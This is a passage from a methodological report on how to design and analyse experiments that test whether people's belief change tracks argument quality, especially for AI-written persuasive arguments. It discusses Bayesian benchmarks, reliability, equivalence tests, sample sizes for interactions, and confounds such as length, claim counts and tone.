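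Suppose someone thinks a claim is 40% likely, so their prior odds are 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. A strong argument with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 2.67, which is a probability of 2.67 / 3.67, or about 73%. A weak argument with a ratio of 1.2 raises the odds only to 0.8, which is a probability of 0.8 / 1.8, or about 44%. The two probabilities differ by 28.3 percentage points before rounding. Now suppose real people move 20 points after the strong argument and 16 after the weak one.

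| | Strong argument | Weak argument | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal belief change | 32.7 | 4.4 | 18.6 | 28.3 |
| Observed belief change | 20 | 16 | 18 | 4 |

These people respond too little to the strong argument and too much to the weak one. The two mistakes nearly cancel in the average, so total persuasion is almost exactly right, but the slope is only a seventh of what it should be.

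This benchmark only makes sense for ratings that express a probability. Someone who rates their support for a higher minimum wage at 40 out of 100 hasn't said that anything is 40% likely. The ideal gap also depends on the starting point. From a prior of 90%, the same two arguments should take a reader to 97.3% and 91.5%, a gap of less than 6 points. Researchers can avoid this dependence by analysing the logarithm of the odds, because an argument with a given likelihood ratio changes the log odds by the same amount from any starting point.

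The calculation also assumes that readers and researchers agree on the likelihood ratios. As *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) explains, Bayes' rule governs how people combine their own prior odds with their own likelihood ratio. Someone who moves from 40% to 60% for the strong argument and to 56% for the weak one has followed the rule if they think the ratios are 2.25 and 1.9. Asking people separately how strong the arguments were would help show whether the 4-point gap comes from misjudging them. A reader's ratio can also reasonably include the reliability of the source, as Hahn, Harris and Corner argue in *Argument Content and Argument Source*. Some response to a weak argument may therefore be sensible trust in the AI.

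If a message contains several arguments, multiplying their ratios is correct only when the arguments are independent. An argument with a ratio of 4 should take a reader from 40% to 73%. A second, independent argument with the same ratio raises the combined ratio to 16 and should take the reader to 91%. If the second argument only rephrases the first, the reader should stay at 73%.

For everyday arguments, researchers may have to convert ratings into likelihood ratios. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) does this in a simulation of how people's beliefs change. For an argument in favour of a claim, it calculates the ratio as 1 + force × support. With full support, an argument with a force of 1 gets a ratio of 2, and one with a force of 0.5 gets 1.5. The formula is a modelling choice, and another formula would give a different ideal slope.

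People also fall short of the benchmark when no AI is involved. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people evidence of 16 strengths in a version of a classic task about drawing poker chips from bags. Participants overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. They treated evidence of strength S, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, as though its strength were 0.88 × S^0.76.

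Under this formula, people would treat a ratio of 4 as about 3.1 and a ratio of 1.2 as about 1.27. From a prior of 40%, they would end at 67% and 46%, a gap of 21 points instead of the ideal 28. Judging an argument is less clear-cut than judging poker chips, so the normal human gap for arguments may well be smaller. The 21-point gap is still probably a fairer comparison for an AI experiment than the ideal gap, and a gap of 4 points would be well below it.

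### What can make a slope look too flat

Random error in quality scores pulls the estimated slope towards zero. The *reliability* of the scores is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between arguments. In the simplest case, where quality is the only predictor and the errors are unrelated to anything else:

> estimated slope = true slope × reliability

With a reliability of 0.5, a true slope of 24 points appears as 12, because two arguments whose scores are 10 points apart differ in real quality by only 5 points on average and so produce half the expected difference in belief change. Recruiting more participants makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias. Averaging scores from more graders reduces it. If one grader's scores have a reliability of 0.5, the average of four graders' scores has a reliability of 0.8, and the estimated slope rises to 19.2.

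Two-level experiments have the same problem when some arguments are mislabeled. If a fifth of the arguments in each of Group A's conditions belong in the other condition, the "strong" average falls to 25.2 points and the "weak" average rises to 10.8, so the slope drops from 24 to 14.4. A good manipulation check can reveal the mislabeling before the experiment starts.

A *ceiling effect* occurs when people reach the top of the scale and can move no further. If everyone in Group A started at 90 out of 100, a strong argument that would otherwise move them 30 points could move them only 10. A weak argument would still move them 6, so the slope would be 10 − 6 = 4.

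A ceiling may have affected the results of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a chatbot's record of right or wrong advice on four questions affected its ability to change students' answers to a fifth. When the students never learned the correct answers, the chatbot changed their fifth answer 88% to 90% of the time, whatever its record, which left little room for a difference. Their confidence moved 43 to 46 points on average, out of a possible 61 or so, and also showed no clear difference. Because confidence had more room to vary, a ceiling probably doesn't explain the whole result. The study compared track records, not argument quality, but a ceiling can hide a quality slope in the same way.

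The average slope can also be zero when every participant responds to argument quality. This would happen if half had a slope of +20 points and the other half had a slope of −20, perhaps because the second group dislikes the conclusion and reacts most strongly against the arguments they find hardest to answer. If each person reads several strong and several weak arguments, a regression can estimate how much the slope varies from person to person.

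Using too few distinct arguments makes the slope uncertain but doesn't bias it. Suppose the argument effects have a standard deviation of 6 points. With four strong and four weak arguments, the standard error of the slope (the typical size of its random error) is at least √(6²/4 + 6²/4) = 4.2 points, however many people take part. If the true slope were 5 points, the estimate would be 1 or lower about one time in six. With 32 arguments of each kind, the minimum standard error is 1.5 points.

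Judd and colleagues show that the number of arguments in a study limits its statistical power, however many people take part. Suppose quality has a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation) and differences between arguments of the same quality account for 30% of the variation in responses. By their formula, a study in which everyone reads the same eight arguments can never have more than about a 20% chance of detecting the effect. With 32 arguments, the limit is about 70%. A regression that leaves out these differences between arguments understates the uncertainty in the slope, and can make a flat slope look much better established than it is.

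The remedy is to give different people different arguments. If 30 people each read 15 arguments, giving each person a different set raises the number of arguments in the study from 15 to 450. A language model can easily write that many, though someone still has to check their quality. Writing a strong and a weak version of each argument also helps, because comparing the two cancels out whatever they share.

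The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn argues on the blog Data Colada that five to ten well-chosen stimuli are often more than enough. He recommends plotting each one's result, since a difference that comes from only one or two of them may have another cause. This is good advice for finding confounds, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty about how people would respond to other arguments, which matters for a claim about strong and weak arguments in general.

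### Why a non-significant slope may not be flat

A slope is statistically significant when an estimate at least that far from zero would be unlikely if the true slope were zero. A non-significant slope could mean that quality makes no difference, or that the study was too small to detect one. Researchers often overlook the second possibility. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result.

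In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the chatbot moved students 7.7 points less when it argued for a true answer than when it argued for a false one (p = .22). The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval from about −20 to +5 points, so the result is compatible with no difference or a large advantage for false answers, but is evidence against a large advantage for true answers on those questions.

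To show that a slope is flat, researchers can use an *equivalence test*. They choose the smallest slope that would matter, such as 5 points in either direction, and run two one-sided tests, one to reject slopes of +5 or more and one to reject slopes of −5 or less. If both tests reject, the slope is close enough to zero to count as flat. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5.

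| Estimated slope | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −1.9 to 3.9 | −1.5 to 3.5 | Flat |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.0 to 5.0 | 3.2 to 4.8 | Above zero, but too small to matter |
| 4 | 3 | −1.9 to 9.9 | −0.9 to 8.9 | Undetermined |
| 12 | 3 | 6.1 to 17.9 | 7.1 to 16.9 | Not flat |

Researchers should set the limits before they see the data, and the Bayesian benchmark can help them choose. In the earlier example, 5 points is less than a fifth of the ideal gap. When there is no theoretical basis for the limits, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study has enough power to detect. With 100 people per condition, the limits would be about 0.4 standard deviations. If belief changes have a standard deviation of 25 points, a slope of 9 could then count as flat, which seems too generous. Narrower limits require more people. To have an 80% chance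 of showing that a slope is flat when its true value is zero, a study needs 429 people per condition with limits of 0.2 standard deviations and 1,713 with limits of 0.1.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on average across studies, language models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than people, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. This null result is precise enough to pass a test like this because the whole interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1. However, about 76% of the variation between the studies' results reflected real differences rather than chance, so the models may have been more persuasive than people in some settings and less persuasive in others, much like the participants with opposite slopes.

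A *Bayes factor* can also provide evidence that the slope is flat. It is the probability of the data if the slope is zero, divided by their probability if it isn't. The second probability depends on how large a slope the rival hypothesis predicts. Suppose the estimated slope is 1 point with a standard error of 2. If the rival hypothesis is that slopes are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, the data are about 4.5 times as probable if the slope is zero. If that standard deviation is 3, they are only about 1.7 times as probable.

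Neither method corrects for a biased estimate. With a reliability of 0.5, a true slope of 8 points would appear as 4, and a large enough study would then wrongly rule out a true slope of 5 or more.

### Comparing slopes between groups

Some of the most interesting questions are about differences between slopes, such as whether people are less sensitive to argument quality when they know the writer is an AI. These differences are much harder to measure than persuasion itself. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). ("Interaction" is the statistical term for a difference between effects.)

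If a study splits N people evenly between strong and weak arguments, the slope is the difference between two averages, each based on N/2 people. If belief changes have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the slope is 2σ/√N. Comparing the slopes of two equal groups involves four averages, each based on N/4 people, so the standard error doubles to 4σ/√N. Gelman assumes that the difference between the two slopes is half the size of the average slope. The ratio of the difference to its standard error is then a quarter of the ratio for the average slope, so detecting the difference with the same power takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

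The figures below are the sample sizes that give 80% power if σ is 25 points.

| What the study estimates | Assumed size | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, compared with a control group | 8 points | about 300 |
| Quality slope | 4 points | about 1,200 |
| Difference between two groups' slopes | 2 points | about 19,600 |

With 1,200 people, the study would have only a 10% chance of finding a significant difference between the groups' slopes. If it did find one, the estimate would on average be more than three times the true difference, because only an unusually large estimate could reach significance.

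The factor falls below 16 when the groups differ more. In a 2023 follow-up post, Gelman calculates that measuring a difference as large as the average effect takes only 4 times as many people as measuring the average effect itself. If the effect is zero in one group, measuring the difference takes no more people than measuring the average effect. In the 1981 experiment by Petty and colleagues, the average slope and the difference between the involvement groups were both between 0.7 and 0.8 units, which is close to the factor-of-4 case and helps explain why 145 students were enough.

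Jones and colleagues also tested whether the truth advantage depended on the chatbot's record. Each of the three comparisons used only 76 to 84 conversations, and its standard error was more than twice that of the overall truth effect. The estimated differences ranged from −27.8 to +36.8 points. Two were statistically significant on this measure, but their size is probably exaggerated because there were so few conversations.

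Researchers sometimes report that the slope is significant in one group and not in the other, instead of testing the difference between the slopes. On Data Colada, Simonsohn lists this mistake among the reasons why so many small studies appear to find interactions. Suppose the slope is 8 points for arguments labelled as human and 4 for arguments labelled as AI, each with a standard error of 3. Only the slope for the human label is significant, but the difference between the slopes is 4 points with a standard error of 4.2, so the study provides little evidence that the label changed the slope.

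## Length, fluency, confidence and other confounds

A *confound* is a feature that changes along with argument quality and has its own effect on belief. Length is the obvious example. Suppose some readers move 6 points further for a strong argument than for a weak one of the same length, and 6 points further for a long argument than for a short one of the same quality:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
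| Strong argument | 14 | 20 |
| Weak argument | 8 | 14 |

The true slope is 6 points. A study that compares long strong arguments with short weak ones will find a slope of 20 − 8 = 12. A study that compares short strong arguments with long weak ones will find 14 − 14 = 0, a flat slope, even though these readers do respond to quality. The general rule is:

> estimated slope = true slope + (effect of one unit of the confound × extra units in the strong arguments)

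A persuasive feature makes the slope of belief change against argument quality look too steep if the strong arguments have more of it, and too flat if the weak ones do. A feature that puts people off has the opposite effect.

Confounds arise easily when a language model writes the texts, because an instruction to change one feature usually changes others. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested chatbot conversations meant to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. One version of the prompt barred the model from using facts, reasoning or alternative explanations. Under that prompt the model wrote 829 words per conversation, about a third fewer than under the standard prompt, and only a condition that asked for brevity produced fewer. It made about 7 claims per conversation, compared with 33 in a condition built around facts. If a researcher treated these two conditions as weak and strong arguments, they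 would differ in evidence, reasoning, length and number of claims.

A prompt's side effects also depend on the model. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused a persuasion prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study and found 2.01 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the original. The researchers think the newer model is the most likely reason, although they did not compare models directly. Experimenters therefore need to measure these features in the texts their own participants read.

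### Length and the number of claims

The best evidence on the number of claims comes from that 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or supply facts and evidence. The instruction to supply information worked best, moving people 10.6 points on average, 27% further than the instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. GPT-4o then counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (r = 0.87). Instructions that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across the study's conditions.

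Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. A separate model checked all 466,769 claims using web searches and rated 81% accurate. One of the most persuasive models, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to supply information, and 62% of its claims were accurate. Under the other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

The number of claims explains these results better than accuracy does. A researcher who used accuracy as the measure of argument quality would find that people moved further for worse arguments, but the less accurate conversations still contained roughly twice as many accurate claims (62% of 25, or about 15, versus 78% of 10, or about 8). When Hackenburg and colleagues held the total number of claims constant, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. Telling one model to make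 information up also did not significantly change its persuasiveness (−0.7 points, p = .16), but this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Choosing texts for their persuasiveness has a similar side effect. In one part of the study, a scoring model picked the reply with the highest predicted persuasiveness from at least 12 candidates at each turn. For the open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points but also added about 1.2 claims per conversation and lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Experimenters who select "strong" arguments by how well they persuade may therefore end up with texts that contain more claims and are less accurate.

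The researchers randomized the instructions but not the number of claims. A model told to supply facts may also sound more expert or stay closer to the topic, so the 0.30 points per claim is an association and may not be the effect of adding one claim.

A later experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), restricted length directly. It set language models against elite competitive debaters in text conversations about British policy. The models' replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the models to about 51 words per reply and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds, the models persuaded people 4.2 points less (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5). Under these limits, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

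The limit removed about 240 words from each of roughly six replies, or about 1,500 words per conversation, so the loss was less than 0.3 points per 100 words removed. In the 2025 study, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, or about 3 points per 100 words. These figures are rough because the limit also slowed the replies and presumably reduced the number of claims. Still, the first few hundred words seem to matter much more than later ones. A 50-word difference could therefore distort the slope in an experiment with short written arguments but hardly matter in a long conversation.

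Practice against the AI led the debaters to write 19% more words per message and make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasion was not significant (+1.0 points, 95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). This is weak evidence against an effect of claims, because at 0.30 points each, 1.6 extra claims would add only about 0.5 points, well within that interval.

Extra claims can also make a message less persuasive. In four experiments with human-written messages, Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, tested the effect of adding several weak arguments to a strong one. For example, the strong argument for rerouting a railway was that it would cut half an hour off the journey. The weak ones were that the route would have fewer curves, less noise and less vibration. Participants rated each proposal on a scale from 1 to 5.

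| Proposal | Strong argument alone | With weak arguments added | With moderate arguments added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovate a cultural centre | 3.88 | not tested | 4.22 |
| Reroute a railway | 3.75 | 3.47 | not tested |
| Renovate a swimming pool | 4.32 | 4.04 | not tested |
| Have a yearly health check | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |

Obermaier and Koch intended the additions about the cultural centre to be weak, but participants rated their strength at about 3.2 out of 5, so this report treats them as moderate. The researchers proposed this explanation only after seeing the result, then tested it in the health-check experiment. There, moderate arguments again increased the effect of the strong one, and clearly weak arguments reduced it. Readers seem to add up reasons of decent quality but average in plainly poor ones.

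The evidence for averaging is fairly good, because all three experiments that added clearly weak arguments had results in the same direction. However, each experiment had only 36 to 62 people per condition, and the reported figures for the railway imply a two-sided p-value of about .08. The experiments are also limited because the weak arguments always came first and differed from the strong one in how desirable the outcome was, not in how good the evidence was.

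By the likelihood-ratio standard, adding a weak reason in favor of a claim can't make the case for it worse. But people who are less persuaded when a weak reason is added may be drawing a sensible conclusion about the speaker. A clinic that mentions a free video about cholesterol as a reason to have a health check probably has few better reasons left to give.

Extra claims can therefore bias the slope in either direction. A model told to write a weak argument may list many trivial reasons, which would lower belief change and make the slope too steep. A model told to write a strong argument may add trivial reasons to its best one, which would make the slope too flat. If these trivial reasons reduce persuasion, subtracting a fixed amount per claim, such as 0.30 points, would make both errors worse.

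### Detail and confidence

A model asked for a weak argument may also hedge more or leave out specifics. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied detail and confidence separately. Their 304 American participants rated factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI answer and rated them again. Detailed answers contained at least two citations, two facts and two statistics, while the others had one citation, one fact and at most one statistic. The researchers kept each original answer as the neutral version and had the model rewrite it in a hesitant tone ("I'm not sure") and an assertive one ("undoubtedly") without changing its content.

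Detailed answers moved people about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position. Hesitant answers moved people 10.6 points on average, neutral answers 15.6 and assertive answers 13.2. Compared with hesitant answers, neutral answers also made people more likely to switch sides, but assertive answers did not.

These figures show roughly how much tone could distort a quality slope. If the weak arguments are hesitant and the strong ones neutral, tone alone adds about 5 points (15.6 − 10.6). If the weak ones are neutral and the strong ones assertive, tone subtracts about 2.4. The slope would shrink most, by about 5 points, if the strong arguments openly admitted the limits of their evidence while the weak ones stated their conclusions plainly.

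The result for detail is harder to interpret because citations, facts and statistics varied together, and length presumably varied with them. Detail may not be a confound, since a second statistic can be a good reason to believe a claim.

Longer answers can also make people more confident without helping them judge whether the answer is right, as Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They showed 179 people AI answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models were older ones that got 50% to 63% of the questions right. Each answer expressed one of three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and had a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none, in which case it was a statement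 of about 9 words. The researchers balanced the nine combinations of confidence and length across questions, so the long explanations did not go with better answers.

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and the data were 25 times as probable if length affected confidence as if it did not. To test whether this confidence was deserved, the researchers estimated the probability that a person would be more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. This probability was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The data were about four times as probable if there was no real difference between the long-explanation and no-explanation scores as if there was one.

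For this reason, an experiment whose weak arguments happened to be longer would probably find too flat a slope. The study doesn't separate length from content, because the long explanations also contained more reasons, but those reasons evidently didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Confidence also had a strong effect. In this experiment "sure" did better than "somewhat sure", whereas in Wu and colleagues' experiment assertive answers did worse than neutral ones. The results are compatible because the middle levels were different. "Somewhat sure" is a mild hedge, while a neutral answer contains no hedge. Researchers who want to match arguments on tone should check the actual wording rather than rely on labels such as "medium confidence".

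### Fluency and complexity

Weak arguments by human writers often contain clumsy sentences and spelling mistakes, which can lower a reader's opinion of the argument. Language models write fluently even when the reasoning is bad, so experiments with AI-written arguments may find a smaller effect of argument quality on belief change than experiments with human-written ones. However, a model asked for a weak argument may write crude prose as well as reason poorly, and the experiment would then overstate the effect of the reasoning.

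In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared the writing of language models with that of people paid to persuade. Participants took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person. For each question, the persuader had to argue for the right or wrong answer, chosen at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer.

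Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Claude's advantage was larger when the persuader argued for the wrong answer (45.7% against 35.4%) than for the right one (88.6% against 85.1%). Claude wrote about 70 words per chat, while the human persuaders wrote 14. On a standard readability formula, Claude's text scored at an eighth-grade reading level and the human persuaders' text scored between third and fourth grade.

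The researchers used *mediation analysis* to find out which differences in writing might explain Claude's advantage. This method estimates how much more of a feature Claude's messages had and how much compliance rises with that feature when the type of persuader stays the same, then multiplies the two. The density of "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally", was 0.15 units higher for Claude, and each unit was associated with 10.4 points more compliance. Maximizers could therefore account for about 1.5 points of Claude's roughly 8-point advantage in these models.

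When the researchers analysed five features together, only maximizers accounted for a statistically significant share of Claude's advantage, at 1.4 points. The estimate for word count was larger, at 4.8 points, but its 95% interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9, so length could explain most of the advantage or none of it. One likely reason for this wide range is that Claude wrote so much more than people did that few conversations were similar enough in length to compare. The analysis left out readability scores, so it did not test whether complex writing helped.

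Even a precise estimate would not have shown that maximizers persuade people, because the researchers randomized the type of persuader but not the persuader's words. Persuaders may choose stronger words when the other person already seems to agree, and as Liu and colleagues point out, maximizers may stand in for unmeasured features. In a follow-up study that supports this caution, DeepSeek V3 used maximizers more often than Claude did, but its overall advantage over human persuaders was not statistically significant.

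Writing can also be so unclear that readers mistake its conclusion. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people misidentified which side the AI was on in about 10% of trials. They moved away from the AI's position in 75% of those trials, compared with 13% of the rest. If a flaw makes it harder to see which side an argument supports, belief change will fall and the slope will steepen, even if nobody notices the flaw. Researchers can detect this problem by asking participants which side the message took, as Wu and colleagues did.

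### Ways to remove confounds

The simplest remedy is to write strong and weak versions that match on length, tone and number of claims. A language model can do much of this rewriting. *VoirDire* (2026), a paper on improving the use of language models as judges of text, includes a prompt for shortening a review by cutting only repetition and filler while keeping every fact, number, name and claim. The researchers check each rewrite before accepting it. A persuasion experiment could use the same method to create long and short versions with identical claims, and so measure the effect of filler alone. Similar prompts can vary other features, such as how emotional the wording is.

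Researchers don't yet know how reliably a model can change one feature of a text and preserve the rest. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) recommends checking each kind of rewrite, for instance with human annotators. *RATE* (2024) describes a way to partly correct for unintended changes, developed for testing programs that score AI responses. The method rewrites a text to reverse one attribute, such as positive sentiment, and then rewrites the result to restore it. Comparing the two rewritten texts with each other, rather than with the original, cancels changes that every rewrite introduces, such as smoother grammar.

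To apply this to argument quality, researchers would have a model rewrite a strong argument as a weak one, then rewrite the weak one as a strong one, and show participants both rewrites. Graders would still have to check the restored argument, because the model may not recover the reasons it removed.

Crossing quality with the confound gives more information than matching. In the opening example, it means using all four kinds of argument: strong and short, strong and long, weak and short, and weak and long. The slope is then the average of 14 − 8 and 20 − 14, which is the correct 6 points. Estimating this average takes about as many participants as an ordinary comparison of strong and weak arguments, but testing whether the slope differs between short and long arguments takes many more. Some combinations are hard to write. An argument that depends on three studies can't be very short, and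 making a weak argument long requires either filler or more weak reasons, which may put readers off.

If the texts already exist, researchers can measure the confounds and control for them in a regression. This works well only if the strong and weak arguments overlap on those features. If every strong argument is longer than every weak one, the data contain no long weak arguments, and the result depends on an assumption about how people would respond to them.

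*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested whether chatbot answers persuaded people more when they were warm in tone or tailored to the user's context. The researchers added answer length and readability to their regression, and neither predicted persuasion. But the manipulations had also changed both features, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the regression could not separate the effects of length and readability from those of warmth and tailoring.

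A regression also adjusts only for features someone has measured, and *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats the confounding features of a text as largely unobserved. Imai and Nakamura (2025), in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, describe a way to adjust for them. They have a language model reproduce each text, and they record the internal numbers the model generates it from. These numbers are enough to recreate the text, so they contain all its features, including any that no one has named. A neural network condenses the numbers into a short summary of the features, other than the one being studied, that affect the outcome, and the analysis adjusts for that summary.

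Imai and Nakamura tested a version of the method on photographs of protests. People tend to see night-time protests as more violent, partly because the photographs more often show fires and clashes. Adjusting for the rest of the image cut the estimated effect of night-time by more than half. Argument quality is harder to separate because the internal numbers also encode the reasoning. If the summary includes some of what makes an argument strong, adjusting for it removes part of the slope of belief change on argument quality.

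Editing a single inference avoids most of these problems. Consider two sentences about a drug trial:

> Those chosen by lottery to get the drug recovered sooner.

> Those whose own doctors had picked the drug recovered sooner.

Both sentences have ten words and the same tone. If a lottery decided who got the drug, the drug probably caused the difference, but if doctors decided, they may have given it to patients who were healthier to begin with.

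*Compared to What?* (2026), a paper on how language models respond to edited prompts, points out that replacing even a single word also shifts vocabulary and grammar, and it proposes comparing the edit with harmless ones. A persuasion experiment with human readers could do this by adding a version of the argument that changes about as many words as the flawed version but keeps the original reasoning. If belief change is 15 points for the original, 14 for the harmless edit and 9 for the flawed version, the flaw accounts for about 5 points of the 6-point drop.

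The main disadvantage of a small edit is that readers may overlook it. Nearly all the students in the Nijmegen experiment on oral exams seem to have missed flaws of this kind. A flat slope in such an experiment could mean that people didn't notice the flaw, and they might still reject an argument whose flaw was obvious.

A single edit, with a harmless edit for comparison, is probably the best of these designs for testing whether people weigh the reasons they read. Crossing is better for measuring how much length or tone matters. Statistical adjustment makes most sense for conversations, because researchers can't fix the text in advance.

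### When the extra words are part of the argument

These remedies can also remove real differences in argument quality. A strong argument may be longer than a weak one because it describes how a study was done, answers an objection or adds a second piece of evidence. If the researcher cuts it to the length of the weak version, it may no longer be as strong, and the experiment would then underestimate how much belief change depends on argument quality.

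In the earlier Bayesian example, a second independent argument justified moving from 73% to 91%. An experiment that allows only one argument per message excludes that 18-point increase. Controlling for the number of arguments in a regression can have much the same effect, because it attributes the increase to the number of arguments rather than their combined strength.

Tone can be part of quality too. Steyvers and colleagues simulated showing people only explanations whose tone matched the model's confidence, as calculated from the probabilities it assigned to its answers. In the simulation, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hedging was useful information in that case, and making every explanation equally confident would have removed it.

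Researchers can decide which features to match across arguments by asking whether a feature could change without changing the support for the conclusion. They should match arguments on filler, which they can delete without losing any reasons, but not on independent evidence, because deleting a piece of it weakens the case. The word "undoubtedly" usually adds no support, while the phrase "in two of the five trials" shows how much support there is.

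Matching messages on confounds such as length doesn't have to remove the difference in quality. The 1981 experiment matched its recordings on length and number of arguments and still found that belief change depended strongly on argument quality among students with a stake in the exam. But researchers should run the manipulation check on the final texts, because trimming or rewriting may remove a clear difference in strength between the drafts.

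## Whether people notice flaws in arguments

For a weak argument to change beliefs less than a strong one, readers usually have to notice that it is weak and then give it less weight. If belief change does not increase with argument quality, readers may have missed the weaknesses, or noticed them without giving the weak arguments less weight.

Suppose an argument moves readers 25 points if they think it is sound and 5 points if they see a flaw in it. If 10% of readers wrongly see a flaw in the strong arguments and 70% see the real flaw in the weak ones, the strong arguments move people 23 points on average and the weak ones 11. The slope is the difference, 12 points. It equals the gap in the share of readers who see a flaw (60 percentage points) multiplied by the belief change lost when they see one (20 points).

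| Readers | See a flaw in strong arguments | See a flaw in weak arguments | Belief change lost by seeing one | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and discount | 10% | 70% | 20 | 12 |
| Rarely notice | 10% | 25% | 20 | 3 |
| Notice but barely discount | 10% | 70% | 5 | 3 |

Training in how to spot fallacies might help people who rarely notice flaws, but it would do little for people who notice them and change their minds anyway. (The calculation is a simplification, since readers can also find an argument unconvincing without being able to say what is wrong with it.)

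Both failures have occurred in experiments without AI. The Nijmegen students probably missed the flaws in the evidence for oral exams. Hornikx and colleagues' participants recognised better evidence but were no more willing to accept the policies.

### Planted errors in an AI's reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people an AI's judgment of whether the behaviour in a picture and caption was morally acceptable, along with the AI's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was error-free. In the rest, the researchers had removed a key step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. Each person saw one example, said whether the reasoning contained an error, and then rated their agreement with the AI's judgment from 1 to 7.

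| Reasoning | Share who reported an error | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that people often agreed with judgments based on flawed reasoning. But agreement fell most for the errors that people noticed most. Contradictions raised the share of people who reported an error by about 54 percentage points and lowered average agreement by 0.69 points. Dividing the drop in agreement by the increase in that share gives about 1.3 points for each additional person who reported an error, compared with 1.6 for invented details and 0.9 for missing steps. This suggests that people who noticed an error agreed with the judgment much less, and that missing steps had little effect mainly because few people noticed them.

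Agreeing despite a missing step can also be reasonable. Participants could see the picture and might have filled in the step themselves, or agreed with the judgment for their own reasons.

The experiment probably overstates how often people notice errors in ordinary use, because it asked participants directly whether there was an error. Answering this before the agreement question may also have made them discount the judgment more.

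### Fallacies under AI and human labels

People might examine an argument less carefully when they think an AI wrote it, perhaps because they assume that computers reason correctly. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested how authorship labels affect judgments of reasoning. They showed 505 Americans 32 comments on news articles about fairly neutral topics, such as digital rights and the environment. Each article had one comment with a fallacy and one without, and different participants saw different versions. The 16 comments with fallacies contained two examples each of eight types, including hasty generalisations, slippery slopes and appeals to tradition.

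People had written all the comments with AI assistance. The researchers randomly told participants that the author was a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or told them nothing about the author. The comments were the same under every label. Participants rated each comment's logical accuracy from 1 to 5. The *fallacy penalty* is the average rating of the sound comments minus the average rating of the fallacious ones.

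| Label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Fallacy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

People rated fallacious comments 2.53 with an AI label and 2.40 with no label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the AI label had made people stop checking the reasoning, they should have rated these comments higher with it than without it. The reported test implies a 95% interval for the difference of about −0.03 to 0.30, so the AI label could have raised ratings slightly, but by much less than the 0.95 points the human label added. The penalty for fallacies was about three times as large under the AI label as under the human one. This is good evidence that an AI label alone does not make people much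 less critical of reasoning.

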